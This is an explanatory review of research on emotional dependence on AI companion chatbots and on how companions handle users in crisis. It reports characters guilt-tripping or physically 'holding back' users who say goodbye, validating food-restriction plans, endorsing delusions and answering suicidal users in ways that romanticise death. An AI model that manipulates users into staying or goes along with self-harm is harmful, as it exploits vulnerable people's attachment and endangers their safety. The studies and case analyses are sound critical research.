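Someone can be attached to a companion without depending on it in a harmful way. Emotional dependence here means reliance that causes distress when the companion is absent, or that displaces sleep, work or other people. De Freitas lists four signs of attachment: staying close to the companion, being upset at losing it, turning to it for comfort, and drawing enough security from it to get on with life. All four also occur in good relationships between people. The last is a benefit, though De Freitas considers the evidence for it the weakest.

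Most studies measure dependence with questionnaires, often adapted from research on addiction or unhealthy relationships. People rate statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots", and researchers combine the answers into a score.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether dependence scales match people's own view of themselves. The 290 participants were Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a general assistant at least once a week. Seventy-four of them, about a quarter, said they felt dependent on chatbots, but even they mostly disagreed with the statements on the scales. Their typical response to the statement about emotional dependence was the lowest possible, the same as everyone else's.

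This seems to be because they meant something different by dependence. They described using a chatbot constantly, relying on it to save time, and handing over things they used to do themselves, such as schoolwork, making decisions or calming themselves down. Many were worried about losing skills. They used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length didn't clearly distinguish the two groups. A rule that flags only very long sessions could miss people like these.

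Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, such as talking to favourite characters, so there was little emotional dependence to detect, and the study doesn't show that the scales fail for companion users. Someone who can't start an essay without ChatGPT has a different problem from someone who can't sleep without saying goodnight to a character, and one score may not capture both. But the study is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that someone has no problem.

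Behaviour can supplement questionnaires. When the UK trial ended, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session. Those who said goodbye had also reported more sadness when conversations ended, so the choice seems to reflect some attachment. But many people are polite to machines, and a brief goodbye is weaker evidence of attachment than giving up a night's sleep would be.

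Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the model more over the month while liking it less, a pattern associated with addiction. They found it in 23% of participants, below the 28% or so expected by chance if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41% (0.68 × 0.41). The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people assigned to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. For warm models combined with emotional conversations, it was one more in every 11. These are early warning signs in people who used the model for minutes a day, and the researchers did not diagnose anyone with a disorder.

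### Roleplay, long memory and minors

None of these trials tested unrestricted roleplay. Guingrich and Graziano let people talk to Replika about whatever they wanted, but didn't require the subscription needed for romantic and erotic conversation. Participants in the UK trial picked from menus of personal or political topics. We don't know whether an adult who writes dark or erotic fiction with a model every night becomes more or less lonely. The results for supportive conversation may not apply, because a person absorbed in a story may not be looking for company.

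Long memory has been studied almost as little. The UK trial is the only one here that randomly varied whether the model had memory, and that memory consisted of summaries of conversations from the previous four weeks at most. Participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, and those whose model did saw it as slightly more of a friend. But memory had no effect on their wellbeing and little on their attachment. A companion that remembers two years of someone's life might have different effects, which a four-week trial couldn't show.

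No trial set out to study minors either. The youngest group were students in their first semester of university. The evidence on teenagers comes from surveys, such as Common Sense Media's 2025 poll of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which De Freitas summarises. In that poll, 72% had tried an AI companion, 18% had used one to practise social interactions, and a third had chosen one over a real person for an important or serious conversation. Some of that third may have had nobody else they felt able to tell, while others may have avoided a conversation that would have helped them more, and the survey can't distinguish between the two. Results from adults are a poor substitute because teenagers are still learning how to make and keep friends.

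## Which features make people depend on a companion?

In experiments, users became more attached to a chatbot when it acted as if it wanted a relationship, and when the conversation was about their own emotional lives. Other experiments show that when a user tries to leave, a character's protests can delay them by roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Nobody has shown that any single feature causes emotional dependence. The usual explanation is a chain of plausible steps, some much better tested than others.

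### Seeking comfort and giving it

In the fullest theory, De Freitas argues that companions appeal to two ordinary human motives. People under stress look for someone who makes them feel safe (attachment), and they want to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed (caregiving).

Few things appeal as readily as a companion to both the wish for comfort and the wish to care for someone. A favourite singer can't answer you, a dog can't discuss a bad day at work, and a friend isn't always available or patient. A companion replies at any hour, seems to understand, rarely judges, and can also tell you that it is lonely. De Freitas predicts that this combination produces unusually strong attachment. It should also make leaving harder, because the user loses a source of comfort and seems to abandon someone in need.

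Dependence might develop like this. A student who can't sleep after an argument with her sister opens the app at two in the morning, when nobody she knows is awake. She describes the argument and gets sympathy. The next night she doesn't have to explain who her sister is, because the companion remembers. It takes her side again, which makes talking to it easier than ringing her sister. When she skips an evening, it sends a message saying it missed her, and she feels guilty.

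### Availability, disclosure, memory and agreement

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, told Scientific American that having one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries "an incredible risk of dependency". This is plausible, but no trial has randomly limited the hours at which people can reach a companion. Availability can't be enough by itself. ChatGPT is as available as Replika, but in surveys that De Freitas describes, ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships, while Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

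Teenagers' own accounts support the idea that availability matters. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find posts probably written by people aged 13 to 17. They extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, used software to group them by subject, and interpreted the groups by hand. Constant availability and freedom from judgement came up in 1,553 posts. Some users liked getting support without needing a parent's permission or an appointment. One practised romantic conversations with a character and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

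The study can't show how many teenagers become dependent, because its keywords favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse. The ages are also uncertain, because a model inferred them from the text. In a check against 1,000 labelled posts, 95% of the posts the model identified as teenage were labelled that way, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

The evidence on disclosure is stronger. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to talk about their emotional lives scored 8.6 points higher on a 100-point scale of reliance on the model than people assigned to debate policy. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. But the scale covered acting on the model's advice as well as wanting to discuss problems with it. People who talk about their own lives get more advice they can act on than people who debate policy, so part of the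 gap may not reflect a stronger bond.

In the same trial, a shared past had little effect on attachment and didn't make the model more likeable or engaging. But memory matters a great deal to some people who are already attached. Namvarpour and colleagues found users who maintained biographies, reminded characters of forgotten events, saved prompts and copied old conversations into new accounts. The researchers call this remembering on the companion's behalf a form of emotional labour. The effort could deepen the attachment, but it could equally result from it.

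Agreement is the least tested step. Kirk and colleagues' warm models differed from the cold ones in several ways, so the trial can't isolate the effect of taking the user's side. One teenager did write that the chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet the teenager's expectations. But in the chat histories that Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a woman kept confiding in a character even though it sometimes criticised her harshly. She gave its advice about her boyfriend so much weight that she said she would hold it responsible if things went badly.

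### A character who seems to need the user

The idea that people become attached to things they look after is older than companion apps. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle argued at the time that people respond to a machine that seems to need care even when they know it understands nothing.

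Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, found the same response among early Replika users. They searched the app's Reddit community for words related to mental health and analysed 582 posts from June 2017 to April 2021. Replika often told people that it was lonely or had missed them. One user felt guilty about not talking to it enough and pictured it waiting by the phone. Another believed they had "raised" a depressed Replika, felt extreme guilt, and couldn't delete it because it was their best friend.

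Laestadius and colleagues concluded that this dependence differs from ordinary overuse of technology because users put what they saw as the companion's needs ahead of their own distress. Knowing that the character was artificial didn't always prevent guilt. In the later study of teenagers' posts, one user said they knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

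More of the Replika posts described bad experiences (218) than good ones (144). That ratio doesn't represent users in general, because the search terms used to find posts included "depressed", "panic attack" and "suicidal". Lonely users mostly said they had been lonely before they found Replika. The app ran on a much older model combined with scripted dialogue, so its exact replies are a poor guide to what current companions say. The study is still useful mainly because it describes guilt as a reason users stay.

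### When the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app.

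On five of the apps, the researchers classed 37.4% of the replies as containing emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies, so a companion can evidently be friendly without protesting when a user says goodbye.

The most common tactic in the audit, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a friendly person might also do. About 13% described holding the user back or refusing permission to leave. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some of these replies may have come from characters written to be possessive. The audit therefore can't show whether a company designed the behaviour or a model picked it up from fiction.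 Staying in character is still a weak excuse when the user has just said they are logging off, because the goodbye comes from the person and not from their character.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

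| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
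| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The researchers report increases of up to fourteen times, which are this large because hardly anyone keeps chatting after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

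Questionnaires suggested that people stayed out of curiosity or anger, and that neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The reply that most directly expressed need was the least effective, which fits poorly with the theory of caregiving. But the participants had known the character for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts that appeals to need work better on people who are already attached. Nobody has tested this prediction. A further experiment found no difference between people who had chatted for 5 minutes and those who had chatted for 15, but it used only the "one more thing" reply.

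That reply kept people longest without making readers any more likely to want to quit. De Freitas told Karpas that, for this reason, tactics people don't recognise as manipulative may be the most harmful. Readers did notice the manipulation somewhat, though, and rated even this reply as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

These experiments measured behavior over minutes, and staying 82 seconds longer isn't dependence. A companion also can't delay a goodbye unless the user says one. In chat records from three services, only 11% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, though the share was higher in long ones.

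### Features for the company and features for the story

Some features exist mainly to bring users back or sell them something, and don't make a character more interesting to talk to. To find them, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, set up new accounts on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025 and recorded every screen. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual money for opening the app each day. Linky and Paradot also gave it to users for turning on notifications.

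Memory and staying in character are different, because users want them for the story. A mystery doesn't work if the detective forgets the murder, and the teenagers who copied out their chat histories were trying to get more memory than the company provided. Such features may also make people fonder of a character, as good writing does in a novel.

Companies can still use a story feature to make sales. Paradot told its user that the character was forming memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the user tried to read them. In Replika, Linky and Paradot, certain actions raise the level of the "relationship" and unlock features such as greater intimacy. Replika also shows a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Some users would enjoy the diary as fiction, but Rauh and colleagues point out that some entries seem to encourage users to reveal more about themselves.

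A practical way to tell the purposes apart is to ask what happens when the user is away. A good memory improves the next conversation whenever it happens. A daily reward is lost if the user skips a day, and a character who complains about being left makes the user feel neglectful for spending an evening away. By this test, a jealous lover in a gothic romance is acceptable as long as the jealousy stays in the story and the app doesn't send jealous notifications.

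Rauh and colleagues recorded only the first sessions with each app, so they can show which features exist but not how months of exposure affect users. Daily rewards may build a habit without any attachment. In the earlier trial that compared Replika with word games, more people kept playing the games than kept using Replika, even though word games don't make people feel guilty about quitting.

### Do long context and few refusals raise dependence?

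Neither long context nor few content restrictions has been shown to make people depend on a companion. For long context, the closest test is the UK trial's comparison of memory, which covered only four weeks. No study has given some people a companion that remembers a year and others one that forgets after a day. The evidence for a link comes from attached users who are upset when a companion forgets. Their accounts show that forgetting hurts people who already care, but they don't show that the companion's memory made those people dependent.

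The link with few refusals is even more speculative, because none of these studies compares a permissive model with a strict one and then measures dependence. A character who never declines anything may give the user no reason to stop, and erotic roleplay may create a stronger bond than small talk. But even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that a companion that refuses or negotiates can seem less like a tool, which might strengthen attachment. Their teenage users also complained about characters that turned sexual when the users had asked for a parent or for comfort, so a lack of limits can drive people away.

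Long context and few refusals could still contribute to dependence indirectly, as any improvement in quality could, by making a service good enough for people to spend their evenings on. If so, the reward schemes and the appeals to stay when users say goodbye would be more obvious targets for intervention.

### Overreliance in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of dependence in chats that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They listed 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as deferring to the AI's judgement about one's feelings or claiming that nobody else can meet one's needs. They also made a separate list of 35 harms, from distress to the loss of human relationships, so a user can be classed as relying heavily on a companion without being classed as harmed.

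Three to five people coded each of 114 transcripts. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts and in 9.8% of the users' messages. Five transcripts accounted for about 61% of the messages that showed any of these behaviours. Harms connected with the AI appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

The 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds because the list includes sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which are what the apps are for. Those two made up 62% of all the instances. Turning to the AI for emotional support, which the researchers label emotional dependence, appeared in 16 transcripts, or 14%. Only five transcripts contained a statement that the user didn't need to talk to other people. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes a problem.

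Their finding that overreliance and harm often occur together is weaker than it looks. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", so some of the overlap between the lists comes from counting much the same thing twice. The sample also provides little evidence about fiction or long relationships, because the researchers removed 41 transcripts that were purely roleplay, and among the users whose chats had dates, the typical history covered only a few hours.

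The team then tested whether open-weight models could find the 14 behaviours, showing them each message with up to five messages on either side. For 12 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 score of 0.70 or more. The best F1 scores were 0.93 for emotional deference and 0.78 for emotional dependence. The detectors failed completely on compulsive return and having no need to talk to others, which are arguably the clearest signs of trouble. These were the two rarest behaviours, with only six examples to test on.

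In use, the detectors would raise many more false alarms than these scores suggest. In the test, one message in five showed the target behaviour, whereas emotional deference appeared in only about 0.7% of the users' messages. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the real cases and is right in 90% of its flags in the test. Out of 500 test messages, it finds 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 10 of the other 400, an error rate of 2.5%. Now give it 10,000 ordinary messages with 70 real cases:

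correct flags = 70 × 0.90 = 63

false flags = 9,930 × 0.025 ≈ 248

Only about one flag in five would be right. The true figure might be higher, because half of the test's negative examples were deliberately difficult, or lower, because the researchers picked each detector's best result on the same conversations they used to score it. A detector like this could reasonably prompt a gentle question after a repeated pattern, but it would be a poor basis for cutting anyone off.

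### Heavy use without dependence

Many people spend three hours an evening on television, novels or online games, and few would call all of them dependent. Writing a long story with a model is at least as active a hobby. Heavy use can also support people. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Replika users said the chatbot was always there and didn't judge them, and those who used it as a friend commonly reported less anxiety. Someone who is ill, grieving or far from home may have good reasons to talk to a companion a lot.

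Loose definitions of dependence cover too many users to identify the ones who need help. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, as measured by the survey's own questionnaire.

The studies offer better criteria than hours:

- **Displacement.** The user gives up sleep, schoolwork or people they would otherwise see. In the teenagers' posts, this marked dependence more clearly than frequency did.
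- **Distress.** Being unable to reach the companion causes more than disappointment.
- **Loss of control.** The user wants to stop or cut down and can't, or continues even though the relationship is making them feel worse.
- **Loss of judgement.** The user hands the companion decisions they used to make themselves, such as whether to leave a partner.

A woman who writes a fantasy saga with a model for three hours a night meets none of these criteria if she sleeps well, sees her friends on Saturdays and forgets about it on holiday. A man who chats for forty minutes a day may meet three of them if he cancels plans to start on time, lies awake when the app is down and has tried twice to delete it.

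Applying the criteria still requires some knowledge of the person's life. A housebound user has fewer plans to cancel, so displacement may not be visible even if the attachment is doing harm. Good results at school can also be misleading. One teenager did well in several hard classes but didn't feel happy about it, because they had spent the lessons thinking about the chatbot.

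## What happens when a user in crisis talks to a character?

Characters often respond badly to people in crisis. In the most direct comparison so far, Character.AI and Replika gave simulated suicidal users far more harmful replies than GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 did. Many of the worst replies were warm and stayed in character. Nobody knows how often such replies harm real people. In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.

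### A real statement inside a story

Suppose a user has spent three weeks playing Aldric, a wounded knight, while the model plays a healer called Maren. One night he writes that Aldric is tired of being a burden, and that after tonight nobody will have to carry him. Maren answers that he has earned his rest and that she will light a lantern for him. That reply would suit a sad story, but it encourages the user to die if he is writing about himself.

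The words alone aren't enough to tell whether a user is writing fiction or expressing his own despair. Novelists often write despairing characters, but someone who can't bring himself to say "I want to die" may have a knight say it for him. He may also use the story to hide a real plan. A roleplay model is likely to treat the line as fiction, because it has instructions to stay in role and everything before the line was fiction.

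In a better reply, the model would step out of the story, ask whether this is about Aldric or the user, and ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide. If he is fine, this interrupts the story for only a line or two. Doing it in every sad scene would be worse, since a writer would soon learn to ignore the question.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers to ten chatbots, including two companions and two Character.AI therapists. All ten responded at once to explicit talk of suicide. But three, including both companions, supported a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising that she meant suicide. Clark chose the chatbots and scored the replies alone, so the study can't establish how common this mistake is.

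*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found a similar pattern. Models' replies improved the situation in 68% of depression cases but in only 31% of homicide cases and 35% of psychosis cases. This may be because the simulated users named their symptoms in the depression cases but mostly described what they were doing in the others. Newer chatbots handle explicit statements from simulated young people much better than older ones did, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, but these are also the easiest statements to recognise.

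### The same crisis on eight chatbots

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants in mid-2026 with the same six simulated users. A model played the users, who ranged from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. They had suicidal thoughts in all 960 conversations, and in half of them they also had a plan. Each conversation lasted 20 turns. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled the replies for nine harmful behaviours, such as glorifying death or taking the place of professional care, and seven protective ones.

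| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok detected the danger in 85% of conversations but still produced harmful replies in most of them, which shows that a chatbot can be unsafe even if it is a general assistant.

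Character.AI and Replika did worse when the danger was greater. When the simulated user had a plan, the average number of harmful behaviours per conversation rose from 6 to 18 on Replika and from 10.6 to 21.2 with Character.AI's best friend character, but fell from 3.0 to 1.3 with GPT-5.5. In these conversations, Character.AI and Replika referred the user to help only 18% of the time, compared with 97% for the general assistants.

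Some of the Character.AI replies turned a disclosure into fiction. When the simulated widow described her plan, the best-friend character answered in the third person, like a novel, and presented her preparations as acts of love, although she had been speaking as herself and hadn't asked for a story. In another conversation, the platform's content filter was triggered only at turn 18, and the character resumed its narration on the next turn.

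The exact percentages deserve some caution. Six experts reviewed the behaviour definitions, but they didn't check how well GPT-5.4 applied them to the conversations. A single reply can also count under several headings, so five instances might come from two replies. And GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's model because OpenAI made both. These problems could change the order of neighbouring rows but are unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

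Human judges also found a large gap between companion chatbots and general assistants. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 15 companions and 10 general assistants with teenage cases involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians, who didn't know which chatbot had written each reply, rated 22% of the companions' responses appropriate, compared with 83% of the assistants'. They gave top marks for empathy to 42% of the companions' responses and 93% of the assistants', even though companions are sold as a source of emotional connection. The study covered only 75 conversations, and many of the models have changed since.

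### Eating disorders and violent fantasies

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* covered a wider range of crises. Across the same 25 scenarios, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, less than half Character.AI's rate, though Replika's rate varied greatly by subject.

| What the simulated user talked about | Harmful replies from Replika |
|---|---|
| Making up for eating | 62.5% |
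| A pledge to restrict food | 56.2% |
| Using substances to cope with trauma | 56.2% |
| Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Violent fantasies about women | 31.2% |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |

The last row seems to contradict Replika's poor result in the 2026 crisis test, but the two studies used different simulated users and definitions of harm. Each figure here is also based on only about 16 to 32 replies. It would be unwise to conclude that Replika is safe for suicidal users.

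The contrast within the table may mean that Replika has safeguards that respond to suicidal language but miss an eating disorder the user describes as self-discipline. In one conversation, it promised to support a user's plan to go without food. About 91% of its replies supported or echoed what the user had said, and only 1.4% refused or set a limit. When the user announced a risky intention, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful.

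In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, by comparison, two chatbots expressed sympathy for a teenager who kept asking how to lose weight quickly, but explained why it was a bad idea. Their advice was formulaic, and they didn't ask about the teenager's circumstances.

### An audit of real conversations

All of these tests used invented users, but Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited real conversations in *When Chatbots Accommodate*. The conversations contained about 47,000 messages, roughly half of them from users. Users had donated 98 of the conversations from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. Another 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks.

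A model sorted the users' messages into five categories: distress with an outside cause, distress without one, requests for help, statements of important beliefs, and messages that showed no vulnerability. It sorted the replies into seven:

- setting a limit, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere
- expressing care
- giving advice
- asking a follow-up question
- validating feelings
- agreeing with a belief
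- anything else

Chu and colleagues then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the preferences that would best explain it:

probability of reply *a* to message type *s* ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Here *Q* is the estimated long-run value of the reply. If a question scores one point higher than advice, the chatbot is about 2.7 times as likely to ask a question as to give advice. The estimates predicted new conversations about as well as simple counts did, so the results depend more on the labels than on this method.

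When users were distressed without an outside cause, GPT-4.1 gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Character.AI gave "anything else" replies, which didn't address the distress, 17 points more often than GPT-4.1. Replika mostly asked questions.

Only 2.1% of all labelled replies set a limit, pushed back or referred the user to outside help. The labelling model missed about two thirds of such replies, so the true figure may be nearer 6%, and most of the users' messages didn't call for one. On GPT-4.1, 54% of these replies referred the user to outside help, compared with 11% on Replika and 6% on Character.AI.

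The audit doesn't specifically measure responses to suicidal users. It also can't show how characters handle a crisis inside a story, because the researchers removed roleplay in which the user spoke as a fictional person or a narrator. That was reasonable for a study of sincere distress, but it excluded users like the one who played Aldric. The users and settings also differed between platforms, which may explain some of the differences in replies.

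### Suicide-themed characters

In November 2024, the news site Futurism reported finding dozens of suicide-themed characters on Character.AI, some of which invited users to talk about suicidal thoughts. Journalists went looking for these examples on a platform with a vast number of characters. The examples show that moderation had let such characters through, but not how common they were or how many vulnerable people used them.

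Some writers have good reasons to want such characters. Removing them by theme would also miss much of the danger, since the best-friend character in the 2026 test had no such theme and still responded badly.

### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

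Much of what the public knows about the chats comes from the family's side of the case. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, characters sent him romantic messages and at least once urged him to stay "loyal" by not engaging with "other women". When he expressed suicidal thoughts to a character, it allegedly kept bringing up suicide and the idea of "shifting" into another dimension, without any meaningful safeguard. In the last exchange, a character asked him to "come home" to her. The request fits a fictional romance, but someone thinking about suicide could take it as encouragement to die.

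The family also makes claims about what the company intended, which the chats can't prove. The *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) accuses AI developers of deliberately giving their systems human qualities to blur fiction and reality. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) said that constant validation, long conversations and a detailed memory were meant to hook children. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* reports that the court refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, which allowed it to continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

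The chats also can't establish why he died. They record what he read and wrote, and when, but not what would have happened without the app. Suicide rarely has a single cause. But if a child tells a character that he is thinking about suicide and it continues the romance, the product has failed him, whatever else was happening in his life.

### Roleplay that feeds a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Clinicians try to acknowledge the person's distress without agreeing with the belief, whereas a good roleplay partner accepts whatever the other player says and builds on it. If a user says he is a prophet, the character becomes his disciple, which works well in a fantasy game but is dangerous if the user really believes he is one.

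*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) draws on 40 reported cases in which a chatbot reinforced a user's delusions. Its sources include news coverage of a man sentenced to nine years for a 2021 plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II, which his Replika companion had encouraged. It also cites *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025), a clinical case report of psychosis linked to AI use that occurred together with substance-induced psychosis. A single case like this can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the substance.

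Aquilina and colleagues simulated pairs of 16-turn conversations to isolate the effect of a delusion. In both conversations of each pair, the user became equally distressed and eventually talked about self-harm or harming others, but in only one did the user hold a delusion, such as believing that the AI was conscious or that they had a divine mission.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models did so in 53 to 61%. In the most dangerous part of the conversation, OLMo 3 7B directed the distressed user towards help in 37.2% of its replies, but in only 8.3% when the user was also delusional.

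These models recognized the user's distress. When the researchers told them to assess it before replying, they rated it about as highly with a delusion as without one. But they seemed to be going along with the user's premise. In delusional conversations, the longer a model accepted the premise, the less likely it was to intervene (a correlation of −0.44), whereas in conversations about ordinary distress the correlation was slightly positive.

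The experiment didn't test models playing a character, but a character card that requires the model to believe in the user's divine mission might make matters worse. The results matter most for people who run small open-weight models at home.

### Do crisis replies get worse in long conversations?

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as conversations get longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened.

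Later research has found that longer conversations are riskier overall, but has not found that each reply becomes less safe. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions while a simulated user pressed them towards one of 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm and manipulation. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one reply to 28.1% with seven. At seven replies, the rate was 5.4% for the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and 58% for Qwen3-32B.

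A longer conversation has more replies that could go wrong, so some increase is inevitable. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, the share of seven-reply conversations with at least one unsafe reply would be:

1 − (1 − 0.098)⁷ ≈ 51%

The actual figure was much lower. Of the seven-reply conversations that went wrong, 56% had done so by the third reply, so new failures became slightly less frequent as the conversations went on. The simulated user may have pressed harder in shorter conversations, so the comparison is rough, but the study offers no evidence that the models' safeguards weakened over the course of a conversation.

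Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. For distress without an outside cause, the estimated chance of a question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, while limits, pushback and referrals rose by about 4. A simpler analysis also showed a decline in questions, but it could have been due to chance. The researchers interpret the change as gradual disengagement, but some users might have needed the referrals, and the study didn't measure whether anyone was worse off.

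Refusals of harmful questions rose instead in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' long dialogues, but a blunt harmful question is easier to recognise than a hint from a familiar user. The crisis and delusion tests lasted only 16 to 20 turns. None of the published tests cited here follows a suicidal user through hundreds of messages, which would be closer to the situation OpenAI described.

### What individual cases can and can't establish

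One well-documented case is enough to show that a chatbot can respond dangerously. The case can also show how the conversation developed and what a company should fix, but not how often such responses happen or whether the chatbot changed the outcome.

Suppose a service has 20 million users and, for reasons unrelated to it, 10 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. That is 2,000 deaths a year, and some of those people would have talked to a character shortly before they died, even if the service had no effect on anyone's risk. If the service raised the risk by 5%, it would cause 100 more deaths a year, and nobody could tell which deaths those were by reading individual cases.

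Accounts of benefit have the same weakness. In the study of students who used Replika, about 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. It may well have saved some of their lives, but the study had no comparison group to show how many would have recovered without it.

Surveys can reach people whose cases never become public. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That number is worrying, but it depends on how the teenagers interpreted what the chatbot wrote. It also doesn't show how many of them acted on the encouragement, or how many of the conversations were fiction.

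## What happens to users and their chats when a service changes or closes?

The company behind a companion controls both the model that writes its replies and the stored chats that let it seem to know the user. If the company changes the model or the content rules, users may feel that a stranger has replaced someone they knew. If it closes or sells the service, they may lose the companion altogether, or a new owner may get their chats. Character.AI's users face both possibilities because the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is trying to sell its platform, including adult users' chats.

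### Memory as an intimate record

A companion service has to keep a user's messages for a character to refer to them later, for example to ask how a job interview went. People talk to Character.AI's characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Over that time, a user may describe their debts, marriage and sexual fantasies, often because the character asked.

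A better memory system makes the stored record more revealing, because it condenses months of chat, which would take a long time to read, into notes on what the user wants, fears and avoids. These notes help a character respond kindly, but they would be just as useful to an advertiser or a blackmailer.

Roleplay chats are easier to misread than diaries, because a stranger may not be able to tell a user's confession from a line the user wrote for a murderer character.

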